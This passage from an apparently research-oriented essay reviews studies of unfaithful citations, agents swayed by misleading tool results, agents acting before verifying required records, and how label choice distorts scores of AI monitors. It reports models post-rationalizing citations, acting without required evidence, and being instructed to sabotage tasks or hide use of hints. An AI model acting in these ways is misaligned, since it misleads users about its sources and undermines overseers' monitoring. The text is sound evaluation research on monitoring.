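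In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the input.

They define the attributable rate as

Pr(model cites the passage | phrase planted) − Pr(model cites the passage | phrase not planted)

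This is the total effect from the hint experiments, with a citation as the behaviour. The table gives the baseline model's range of results across the four datasets.

| Where the phrase went | Cited with the phrase | Cited without it | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 2.9% to 14.8% | 0% | 2.9 to 14.8 points |
| A passage swapped in from another question | 2.2% to 10.8% | 0% to 0.9% | 2.1 to 10.8 points |
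| A passage that the answer already cited for another sentence | 79% to 90% | 100% | −21.1 to −10.4 points |

The bottom row shows why the control is needed. Here Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, and they had chosen only passages that the model already cited somewhere. The model therefore cites the passage 100% of the time without the phrase, and adding the phrase could only leave that rate unchanged or lower it. The rate of 79% to 90% came from this rule for choosing passages, so it isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, the same cases gave attributable rates of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Only one of the datasets had enough questions to make that estimate precise.

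The top row is Khan and Bhuyan's main result. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions (the source of Wallat and colleagues' questions), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. Across the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, the phrase moved 145 of 1,123 citations, about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web text and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences lowered its rate.

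The control rate in this row has to be zero. Without the phrase, the input is identical to the original, so at temperature zero the model repeats its original answer, which by definition did not cite that passage. The control therefore can't show how often a passage would gain a citation after some other small edit, such as adding four irrelevant words. The middle row offers some reassurance: across all the models in the study, swapping in an entire passage from another question attracted a citation in only 17 of 7,625 cases. Changing the input rarely draws a citation by itself, so the planted words probably matter.

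The normative label is less certain. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt tells the model to use only the numbered passages, and after the planting, one more passage contains words from the claim. They accept that citing it might count as obeying the prompt. That doesn't fit the Ledger case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" does not say whom he plays. But four words can state a complete fact, as in "Berlin is Germany's capital", and a passage that ends this way does support the claim. An ideal reasoner could then cite either passage. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many of the moved citations are like this. Labeling whether each altered passage supports the claim would show how many are.

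They also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other teams had trained from the same baseline model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the baseline. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no clear difference from it on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate of unfaithful citations on all four, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%). The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the rewards depended on the final answer and sometimes the search steps, but never on the citations.

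### What moved the citation may not have moved the answer

In the Ledger case, the planted words changed the citation but not the answer. Khan and Bhuyan interpret this as post-rationalization. But the model could also have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then chosen a citation by matching words, in which case the article would have caused the answer and the citation would still have changed. The planting test therefore gives C for the citation and leaves C for the answer unknown.

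There is some direct evidence from inside a model that the two labels can disagree. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how each copy changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence. An important early step was matching a name in the question to the same name in the document. The activity at the answer word was not among the strongest influences, though one might expect it to matter most.

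They then amplified the parts of the model that promote citation by 20%. This restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. Citation and correctness may not be completely separate, though, because the same change also raised the share of correct answers on the harder HotpotQA questions from 55% to 64%. They tested only one small model, and they searched for the relevant parts using questions built from a single template.

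To learn what caused an answer, a tester has to change the evidence for it, as Abbas and colleagues did by altering numbers in the passages they gave to models. They assume that a system which cites passages should report what the passages contain, so N = 1. Their "did" label records whether the model gives the altered number. Among the claims they could label, the share that kept the old number ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, the share rose with model size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory still cited a passage, even though the passage no longer contained the number. Claims that came from the passages carried citations about as often.

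Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and found similar percentages, but for opposite kinds of disagreement between the labels. In Abbas and colleagues' test, 8.2% of claims kept the old number when the passages said otherwise (N = 1 and C = 0 for the answer). In Khan and Bhuyan's test, 9% to 15% of citations on the Wikipedia datasets moved because of a meaningless phrase (N = 0 and C = 1 for the citation). Neither team ran both tests on the same claims, so the overlap is unknown.

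Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below 57%, and two are convincing. Wallat and colleagues measured citations instead of answers, and their highest figure came from a condition designed to provoke the error. The third reason is that Abbas and colleagues' own rates were 12% to 22% before they removed the original number from passage titles. That kind of leak can't have raised Wallat and colleagues' figure, because they added a phrase and replaced nothing.

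The rates for answers also depend on the set-up. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. As with the fabricated trials in MedCounterFact, N = 1 holds only if the task is to report what the passages say.

### Documents that change the next search

A search agent reads documents over several steps, and a document can help it without containing the answer. One HotpotQA question is about the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. A passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle gives the agent a name to search for, even if it doesn't mention her party.

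Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tried to measure how common such documents are. They built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B that could search Wikipedia up to four times and read up to ten passages per search, and gave it 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. For each document the agent read, they deleted the document and reran the agent from that step. After dropping questions the agent had answered in a single turn, they had 23,322 observations.

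They compared each new run with the original on how well the final answer matched the correct one, how high the documents that HotpotQA marks as supporting evidence ranked in the next query's results, and how many turns the agent took. They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the three to get a score, which is their label for whether the evidence did affect the agent. A deletion that changes nothing scores 1.4, and a higher score means the deletion hurt the agent on balance.

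To label whether a document should change the answer, they gave the document and its question to a model that had not seen the rest of the search. They counted the document as useful if the model answered better with it than with no document.

| | Deleting it hurt the agent | Deleting it did not hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the fresh reader | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Did not help the fresh reader | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

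Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the term "bridge evidence" for the 8,331 documents that were useless to the reader but influenced the agent. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

The figure of 35.7% adds little to the correlation, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the reader, so nearly all fell in the bottom row. Deletion hurt the agent in 36.8% of cases. If the two scores were independent, these totals alone would put 35.6% of documents in the bridge cell. Comparing the rows is more informative. Deletion hurt the agent for 34.0% of the documents that helped the reader and 36.9% of those that did not, so the reader's result barely predicted the agent's behaviour.

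The reader is part of the problem. Its answers scored an average of 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the questions need two documents, so even a perfect reader would usually fail with only one, and a low score doesn't imply N = 0. An ideal reasoner in the agent's position, with nine other passages available and several searches left, would read the passage about Lingle and search for her, so N = 1 for the next query.

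The two scores also use different contrasts. The reader's score compares one document with none and measures only the change in the answer, while the agent's score compares a full set of passages with the same set minus one and combines three outcomes. As with the old and new sentences in VitaminC, labels from different contrasts can disagree even if the model makes no mistake. For many of the bridge documents, the agent may have used the evidence as it should have, with N = 1 and C = 1 for the query. Citing 35.7% as the rate at which agents depend on evidence they ought to ignore would therefore be wrong.

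Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also replaced the reader with the scores that a search engine uses to rank documents. The bridge cell then held 27.2% of the documents, and the correlation was again close to zero. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one weak reader, but a search engine's ranking is even further from an ideal reasoner. The check also left out the 59% of observations on which the two ranking scores disagreed.

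### Was it the document or the deletion?

The "did" labels have a weakness too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used the same hardware throughout, but they describe the agent as only approximately deterministic. They don't report replaying runs with nothing deleted, which would have shown how often a run changes by itself. They expect any remaining noise to have little effect over so many observations.

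Random effects can cancel out in an average, but they don't cancel out in the bridge cell, which counts cases above a threshold. If half of all deletions sent the agent down a slightly different path for no good reason, and half of those paths happened to be worse, the average effect would be about zero, yet a quarter of all documents would count as influential. The study's averages look rather like this. On average, deleting a document improved the final answer by 0.02 and the next search by 0.05, and added 0.13 turns. The mean combined score was 1.391, just under the value for no effect.

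These averages could reflect noise, but they could also reflect real effects that cancel out, since some documents help an agent and others distract it. Replays with nothing deleted would measure the system's randomness. Deleting clearly irrelevant documents would then show how much the agent reacts to any change in its input, much as the reworded exam questions did in the test of the patient's gender.

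The threshold also doesn't match the causal label. If deleting a document improves the agent's answer, the document had an effect and C = 1, but it falls into the "did not hurt" column with documents that had no effect. Adding the three outcomes together can also hide an effect. If a deletion lowers the answer's score by 0.7, this adds 0.35 to the total, and if the agent also stops two turns earlier, this subtracts 0.4. The total is then 1.35, and the document counts as unimportant even though the answer was much worse without it. A tester who wants to compare N with C should keep separate labels for the answer, the query and the number of turns.

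Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked at queries alone, checking which names of people, places and things in the documents the agent read appeared in its next query. Names concentrated in the supporting documents appeared 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other documents. This fits the Lingle example, but their count doesn't exclude names already in the question, which an agent might repeat without using a document. They had also expected names from bridge documents to stand out, but these did not. Under a somewhat stricter threshold for influence, 3.2% of the names in bridge documents reached the next query, compared with 4.5% of those in documents the study classed as useless. The researchers suggest that bridge documents contain many unimportant names, which dilute the few useful ones.

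### Results that an agent should set aside

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, used a comparison in which it is clearer whether the evidence should change the answer. They kept an agent's instructions, tools and settings the same and varied only whether the tools returned correct information, misleading information or nothing. In the main misleading condition, a search returned paragraphs from pages other than the one the agent needed. An ideal reasoner who noticed the mismatch would ignore them and do at least as well as with no results.

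| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA figures measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the others are percentages of correct answers. On FEVER, accuracy was 56 points lower with misleading results than with none, so the misleading results must have changed at least 56% of the verdicts. They probably changed more, because a change from one wrong verdict to another doesn't affect accuracy. If an ideal reasoner would have kept the original verdict, all of these are discordant cases with N = 0 and C = 1.

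That condition may not hold in every case. A model that interprets the task as judging a claim only from what it finds could reasonably answer "not enough information" when the search returns nothing relevant, but it would lose a point whenever Wikipedia does settle the claim. The scores don't separate these responses from answers that repeat something false. In the calculator test, a reasoner with no reason to distrust the calculator should believe its output, so N = 1 for a wrong result that looks plausible, and the fall in accuracy is due more to the faulty tool than to poor judgment.

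Qwen2.5-7B often recovered from a misleading early search when later searches could return correct pages. Its score on HotpotQA was then 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it achieved when all the results were correct. A causal label for the early result would depend on what the tester measured, because the result may have changed the agent's next query in many runs without changing the final answer.

These models, like those in the citation studies, are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

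### When an agent has enough evidence to act

A search agent's mistake usually ends in a wrong answer, which someone can still check. Other agents issue refunds, send documents or change records. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, studied such agents with a benchmark called SafeActBench, which has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Each case comes with a list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts. If R(a) is the list for action a, then:

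Action a is supported if and only if the agent has established every fact in R(a) before it takes action a.

For example, an agent asked to refund a charge, C2, must first confirm that C2 is a duplicate, that the customer is still eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge, C1, establishes none of this, even if C1 is for the same amount. An agent that refunds C2 without these checks has taken an unsupported action, even if C2 turns out to be a duplicate.

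A program applies the rule by checking the agent's tool calls and their results. To check the lists, Lin and colleagues had two annotators judge 120 cases without seeing the official requirements, and the annotators agreed with each other on whether the action was supported in 95.8% of them. In a separate audit of 300 agent runs, human reviewers overturned the program's verdict in five. These results make the rule a much firmer basis for a normative label than the fresh reader in the search study.

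Current agents often break the rule. Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools). In tasks that required a single action, 37% to 67% of the agents that tried to act did so before finishing the required checks.

That figure describes what the agents had seen, not whether the evidence affected what they did. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed the records in 43 of the single-action cases and reran three agents, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. In one version, they made a decisive record unavailable. Under the support rule, the agent should act when it can read the record and hold back when it can't, so N = 1 for the action. Deng and colleagues' ablation test on fact-checking models also had stopping as the right response to missing evidence.

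| Agent | Pairs of runs | Acted with the record, stopped without it (C = 1) | Acted both times (C = 0) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 42 | 19 | 22 | 1 |
| GLM | 43 | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen | 43 | 19 | 23 | 1 |

Withholding the record lowered how often the agents acted by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs without it. The two labels disagree in 64 of the 128 pairs in the table, with N = 1 and C = 0.

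The labels for individual cases are less reliable than the totals because Lin and colleagues ran each altered case only once per agent, and the models' answers vary from run to run. If an agent acts half the time without the record, chance would decide which label the case gets. But chance can't explain the overall effect, at least for DeepSeek and Qwen, which acted in all but one of their paired runs when the record was available.

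In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the missing record, the agent called the tool that would normally have supplied that record. Lin and colleagues caution that the agent may have used the tool to look up something else, or called it only after acting. A monitor that checked whether the agent had called the right tool would have passed nearly all of these runs.

### Contradictions and assurances

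In 22 of the cases, Lin and colleagues also made a version in which the record was available but contradicted a requirement for the action, again with N = 1. This lowered the rate of action by 54.5 to 70.0 points. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the larger effect may not mean that agents notice a contradiction more readily than a gap. In a second harness, when compared on the same cases, DeepSeek and GLM acted about equally often under both changes (5 of 20 cases under each change for DeepSeek, and 5 and 6 of 22 for GLM).

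The strangest result was that reassuring the agents made them act less often. When Lin and colleagues kept the record unavailable but had the requester say that someone had already checked it and that it was satisfactory, the number of cases in which the agents acted fell from 23 to 6 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 10 for GLM and from 23 to 6 for Qwen, out of 43 each. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had almost no effect (21, 20 and 21 cases).

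Under the support rule, an unverified assurance doesn't establish the missing fact. The agent should hold back with or without it, so N = 0 for adding the assurance. Yet adding it changed the outcome in at least 17, 10 and 17 cases, apart from any random variation between runs. These cases are discordant even though the agents' behaviour improved, because the assurance should have made no difference. It may have drawn their attention to the gap, or made the request look suspicious, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that the agents that held back understood why they should, since Lin and colleagues don't count the absence of an action as a correct refusal.

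They also distinguish support from reliance, noting that their logs show what information was available to an agent and what actions it took, but that neither establishes what the model relied on internally. An agent that reads every required record and then issues a refund has taken a supported action, even if it would have issued the refund without reading them. The three agents acted in 119 of the paired runs in which the decisive record was available, and in 64 of those pairs they also acted without it. Even in those 64 pairs, the agents may have used the record when they had it and guessed when they didn't.

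## How the wrong label distorts a monitor's score

Suppose a hospital wants a monitor that reports whether its prescribing assistant's answers depended on the evidence in each chart. A tester collects 1,000 cases, each with one piece of evidence, and gives every case both labels. The counts below are invented.

| | Did change the answer (C = 1) | Did not change it (C = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
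| Should change the answer (N = 1) | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Should not change it (N = 0) | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The 150 cases resemble the ignored allergy note, and the 50 resemble the user's persuasive guess. Together they make 200 discordant cases.

A monitor that flags exactly the 500 cases in which the evidence changed the assistant's answer has an accuracy of 100% against C. If the tester has only normative labels, the same monitor's accuracy is 80%. It flags 450 of the 600 cases with N = 1 (a sensitivity of 75%) and leaves 350 of the 400 cases with N = 0 unflagged (a specificity of 87.5%). All 200 of its apparent errors are cases in which the assistant kept an answer it should have changed or changed one it should have kept.

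A task-solver is a monitor that never looks at the model. It reads the question and the evidence, works out whether the evidence should change the answer, and gives that as its verdict. If it solves every task correctly, it scores 100% against N. Against C it scores 80%, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it is wrong in all 200 discordant cases. It would also give the same verdicts about any other model, even one that ignored every chart. A tester who had only normative labels would choose the task-solver over the monitor that is always right about whether the evidence did change the answer.

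Guan and colleagues had a similar problem with a different pair of labels. In two of their tests, a model had instructions to sabotage a task, and their monitors often flagged runs in which it tried and failed. These runs were labeled harmless, so the flags counted as false positives. As a short-term fix, the researchers filtered out some of the ambiguous cases.

### How far the two accuracies can differ

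Let d be the share of all cases that are discordant, here 0.2. Let y be the share of all cases that are discordant and in which the monitor's verdict matches N. Then:

accuracy against C = accuracy against N + d − 2y

When N and C agree, the monitor gets the same mark under either label. In a discordant case, it must match one label and miss the other. Changing from N to C therefore subtracts y from the monitor's score and adds d − y. For the task-solver, y = 0.2 and the formula gives 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. For the monitor that is always right about the model, y = 0 and the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

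Suppose a developer reports 90% accuracy against N, and d is 0.2. The monitor disagrees with N in only 10% of cases, so it must match N in at least half of the discordant ones, and y lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Its accuracy against C could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Adding more cases of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. To narrow it, the tester needs to know what the monitor did in the discordant cases.

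### When a monitor's errors depend only on the model

A monitor that reads a single measurement of the model's internal activity and never sees the chart might not be able to solve the task at all. Whether it makes a mistake may depend on C but not on N. If its sensitivity and specificity against C are both 90%, it will look worse when scored against the normative labels.

The evidence changed the answer in 450 of the 600 cases with N = 1. The monitor flags 405 of these and wrongly flags 15 of the other 150, so it flags 420 of the 600, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. Of the 400 cases with N = 0, the answer stayed the same in 350 and changed in 50. The monitor correctly leaves 315 of the 350 unflagged and misses 5 of the 50, so it leaves 320 of the 400 unflagged, an apparent specificity of 80%.

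A convenient summary is J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If the monitor's errors depend only on C, then:

J against N = J against C × [P(C = 1 | N = 1) + P(C = 0 | N = 0) − 1]

The factor in brackets is 0.75 + 0.875 − 1 = 0.625, so J falls from 0.8 to 0.5. J is also the difference between how often the monitor flags positive cases and how often it flags negative ones. This monitor does not detect N directly, so it flags the two rows of the table at different rates only because the evidence changed the answer in 75% of the top row and 12.5% of the bottom row, a difference of 62.5 points.

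*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves an equivalent result for classifiers when a fixed share of the examples labeled as each class actually belongs to the other. The same arithmetic applies to normative labels, although they are correct answers to a different question rather than mistakes.

Because the factor is the same for every such monitor tested on the same cases, J keeps them in the right order, but accuracy may not. Against C, a monitor that flags everything has an accuracy of 50%, while one with a sensitivity and a specificity of 55% has an accuracy of 55%. Against N, the first scores 60% and the second 53%. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Menon and others proved that the average of the two error rates is the only measure built from those rates that always avoids this problem. That average ranks monitors in the same order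 as J.

### Why monitors that read text look better than they are

Many monitors are language models that read the question, the evidence, and the other model's reasoning and answer. They can judge whether an allergy note should change the answer. When the reasoning doesn't make clear what decided the answer, such a monitor may assume that the model used the evidence as it should have. Its errors against C then concentrate in the discordant cases, where its verdict agrees with N.

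Suppose a text-reading monitor is right in 95% of the 800 cases where the labels agree, but matches N in 160 of the 200 cases where they disagree. The table compares this monitor with the other three.

| Monitor | Accuracy against N | Accuracy against C | Accuracy against C, discordant cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right about the model | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors depend only on C | 74% | 90% | 90% |
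| Reads text and leans on the task | 92% | 80% | 20% |
| Task-solver | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Against N, the two monitors that know least about the model come out on top.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that a classifier usually looks worse than it is when its errors are unrelated to those in the reference, and can look better when the errors are strongly correlated. Correlation is likely when the classifier and the reference are based on the same process. A text-reading monitor and a normative label both come from reading the question and the evidence, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

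*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the reference test detects only half of the patients who have typhoid and never gives a false alarm, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, comparing them gives the correct estimate of 80% for the new test's sensitivity. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the estimate is 96%.

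Dividing J by 0.625 corrects for the wrong label for the monitor whose errors depend only on C, because 0.5/0.625 is 0.8. But if the text-reading monitor favours N equally in both kinds of discordant case, its J against N is 0.84, and the division gives 1.35, which is above J's maximum of 1. A weaker tendency to follow N could produce a plausible but wrong figure. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated, a situation the methods were not designed for.

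### What happens when the model improves

A perfect task-solver's accuracy against C is always 1 − d. If the hospital's assistant improves until only 2% of cases are discordant, the task-solver will score 98%, although it still has no information about the assistant. A monitor that detects the effect of evidence with 95% accuracy in every kind of case will score only 95%. But the task-solver will be wrong on all 20 discordant cases in each 1,000, and these include the ignored allergy notes that the hospital bought a monitor to find.

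The tester also has fewer cases to learn from. If a monitor is right in 14 of 20 discordant cases, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a related "vanishing signal problem". Many tests of whether models explain themselves honestly depend on the model making reasoning errors or being tricked, which happens less often with better models.

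A more capable model doesn't always have fewer discordant cases. If the task is to report what a document says, a model that memorized more in training may rely on the document less, as the larger models did when researchers altered the numbers in their passages. Discordant cases can also still be common for agents. In the test where a decisive record was unavailable, half of the paired runs were discordant, so a task-solver would have been wrong about half of them.

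### A ranking of monitorability that ranks the models

Developers also compare models by how easy they are to monitor. If they use N as the label, a monitor that is always right about the model again scores 1 − d. It gets 95% on a model with d = 0.05 and 70% on one with d = 0.30. The developers would conclude that the second model is harder to monitor, even though the monitor is equally reliable on both. Its scores here measure only how often each model responds to evidence as it should.

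Choosing a metric more carefully does not remove this effect. Guan and colleagues reject accuracy and F1 for comparing models. Both metrics can change when a behaviour becomes rarer, even if the monitor recognizes it equally well. F1 combines a monitor's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct. A monitor with 99% sensitivity and specificity has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases are positive and about 0.66 if 1% are. Guan and colleagues instead multiply sensitivity by specificity, which gives 0.98 in both situations and 0.25 for a monitor that guesses by tossing a coin.

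But this product exaggerates the distortion when the labels are normative. Suppose the share of discordant cases is the same for N = 1 and N = 0. The monitor that is always right about the model would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, on the better model and 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, on the worse one.

Causal labels avoid this error, but evidence affects different cases in different models, so a comparison may still use harder questions for one model than for another. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) guarded against this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, which compared the effects of passing each token through the same layers 4, 6 and 8 times. In some tests, they gave the model the correct answer as a user's guess and told it to hide any use of it. They kept only the questions on which the added information raised the success rate at all three numbers of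 passes.

On logic problems, the monitorability score for Wang and colleagues' smaller model fell from 77.9% with 4 passes to 41.8% with 8. They then checked whether such changes simply followed changes in the models' success rates. Across 32 combinations of task, model and instruction to conceal, the correlation was −0.126 and not statistically significant, which makes it less likely that the fall merely reflected a change in model quality. A drawback of their selection is that it drops any question that, at one of the settings, a model solves just as often without the guess.

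### Scoring the discordant cases separately

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy against C separately for the cases where N and C agree and the cases where they disagree. The monitor that relies on the task scores 95% on the first group and 20% on the second, a difference that its overall accuracy of 80% doesn't show.

The tester needs both figures because a monitor that always gave the opposite of the normative label would score 100% on the discordant cases and 0% on the rest. The two kinds of discordant case also need separate scores. A monitor that never flags anything is right about all 150 cases where the model ignored good evidence and wrong about all 50 where bad evidence swayed it. Its score is 75% if the tester pools the cases, but 50% if she averages the two rates.

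When discordant cases are rare, the tester can add more of them to the test set. If a monitor's accuracy is *a* on cases where the labels agree and *b* on discordant ones, its accuracy in normal use is (1 − *d*)*a* + *db*, where *d* is the share of discordant cases in normal use. She can estimate *b* from a test set with many discordant cases and *d* from a random sample of charts. To find the extra cases, she has to write both labels for a large number of charts, which may be the most work of any part of the test.

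An experiment may not supply a trustworthy causal label for every case. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) omit specificity because they think experiments that add or remove evidence seldom establish that it had no influence. Evidence can leave the rate of one answer unchanged and still shift others, as with the allergy line that moved a model to cephalexin and not clindamycin. The tester can reduce this problem by checking every possible answer. If the model's answers vary from run to run, she should also score the monitor on whole cases.

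### A baseline that never sees the model

A tester can find out how much a monitor owes to solving the task by building a second monitor that has to rely on the task alone. It gets the question and the evidence, but not the model's answer, reasoning or internal activity. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, call this a prompt-only monitor. They define the uplift from reading a model's reasoning as

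uplift = accuracy of the best monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning − accuracy of the best monitor that reads only the prompt

They prove that this uplift is never negative and is at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the reasoning adds about the property (the mutual information, given the prompt), so the uplift is zero if the reasoning adds nothing. Their theory concerns properties of a model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test, but a tester can make the same comparison with causal labels.

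Suppose the best a prompt-only monitor can do on the 1,000 cases is work out N and use it as its guess for C. The baseline is then 80%. The monitor whose errors depend only on C beats this by 10 points. The one that reads text and relies on the task doesn't beat it, even though it scores 92% against N. At d = 0.02 the baseline is 98%, so even a perfect monitor can add only 2 points.

Bürger and colleagues looked at diagnoses that a model almost never reached without first writing out its reasoning. In one difficult task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses of this kind, but the model almost never said so in its reasoning. A monitor that knew sex was relevant to the disease could flag these cases correctly without finding anything in the reasoning. A tester who left out the baseline would credit the monitor with reading the model well.

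*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports large baseline scores for tests of tools that translate a model's internal activity into English. Earlier researchers had tested such tools with questions like which currency a country uses, after the model under study had read the country's name. Using a Llama model's internal activity, the better of two tools answered 64% of the questions correctly. The same Llama model also scored 64% when it read only the original text and the question. With a Ministral model, the tool scored 61%, and the model scored 68% from the text and question alone. These questions therefore couldn't show whether the tools had found anything inside the models.

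*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortcut in tests of explanations. In these tests, one language model tries to predict how another will classify a text, with or without explanations of the other model's behaviour. The other model had misclassified half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70%, which required them to reproduce at least 40% of the other model's errors.

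A baseline with no access to the model can score higher than a perfect task-solver because models tend to go wrong in similar places. The tester should therefore run the baseline and not just calculate its score from d.

Explanations added little to the predictors' scores in Poché and colleagues' study, and explicitly asking the predictors to imitate the other model generally lowered their scores. The gains from explanations were clearest on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder to solve. Hiding the class names created a new shortcut, as the highest-scoring "explanation" only revealed which hidden label stood for which class, for example that Class_0 meant "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend using many of the model's errors and tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, though they tested only fairly small predictors that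 did not reason before answering.

The result also depends on what the baseline may see. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, predictors saw a model's answer about one person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted its answer about a similar one. They did this with and without the model's explanation. The measure of improvement is

normalized gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

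One study found that explanations raised accuracy across 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Karvonen and colleagues gave their predictors a whole conversation and asked whether particular edits would change the model's behaviour, and adding the model's own explanation didn't help. After they trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. They suggest that the different tasks may explain why the two studies disagree.

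Normalized gain is unstable when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 98%, one extra correct answer in 100 counts as half of the possible improvement.

### Cases written to expose a shortcut

A monitor can use a shortcut even when it looks at the model's reasoning. It might check only whether a run mentions a hint and gives the hinted answer. Guan and colleagues' handwritten cases reveal this shortcut because the run does both but reaches the answer for another reason. For instance, a model might note that a professor favours D, solve the problem independently and also get D.

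They used the same method for mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known routes to the answer. When a model got the right answer, they assumed it had followed one of these routes, and the monitor had to find that route in the model's reasoning. These problems supply no reliable negatives, because a model with a wrong answer may have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic error. Without the handwritten negatives, a monitor that reported a valid route every time would get a perfect score.

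A monitor can also take a shortcut by using the difference between runs with and without the hint. Suppose 900 negatives come from runs without the hint and 100 from runs with it, and a monitor gets all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. Its pooled specificity would be 90%. Guan and colleagues calculate specificity separately for each group and take the square root of the product, which in this example is zero.

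Handwritten cases have the advantage that the author decides what the reasoning shows. But no model produced the answer, so they test only whether the monitor reads the text correctly, not whether it would notice that a real model's reasoning left out the true cause. They are most useful for ruling out a shortcut the tester has already thought of.

### Shuffling what the monitor reads

A tester may not be able to list every clue that a test gives away. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the clues by giving monitors the wrong material. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes another model's internal activity in English, and a partner model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Denamganaï asked whether a monitor could use these descriptions to tell true statements from false ones.

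In the main test, each monitor saw one true account of a conversation and up to eight false ones, made by altering one or two details of the true account. Its score was the share of false accounts that it ranked below the true one, so guessing would give 50%. But all the false accounts were edited copies, and they might have something in common that gave the true one away. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with a description from a different conversation and kept the accounts the same. The score on this second run is the shuffled-evidence baseline, and the gain is

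gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

This has the same form as the normalized gain for explanations. A language model scored 61.5% when it read descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activity and 56.3% when it read the wrong descriptions, so its normalized gain was only 12%. When it read the conversation itself, its gain was 99.7%.

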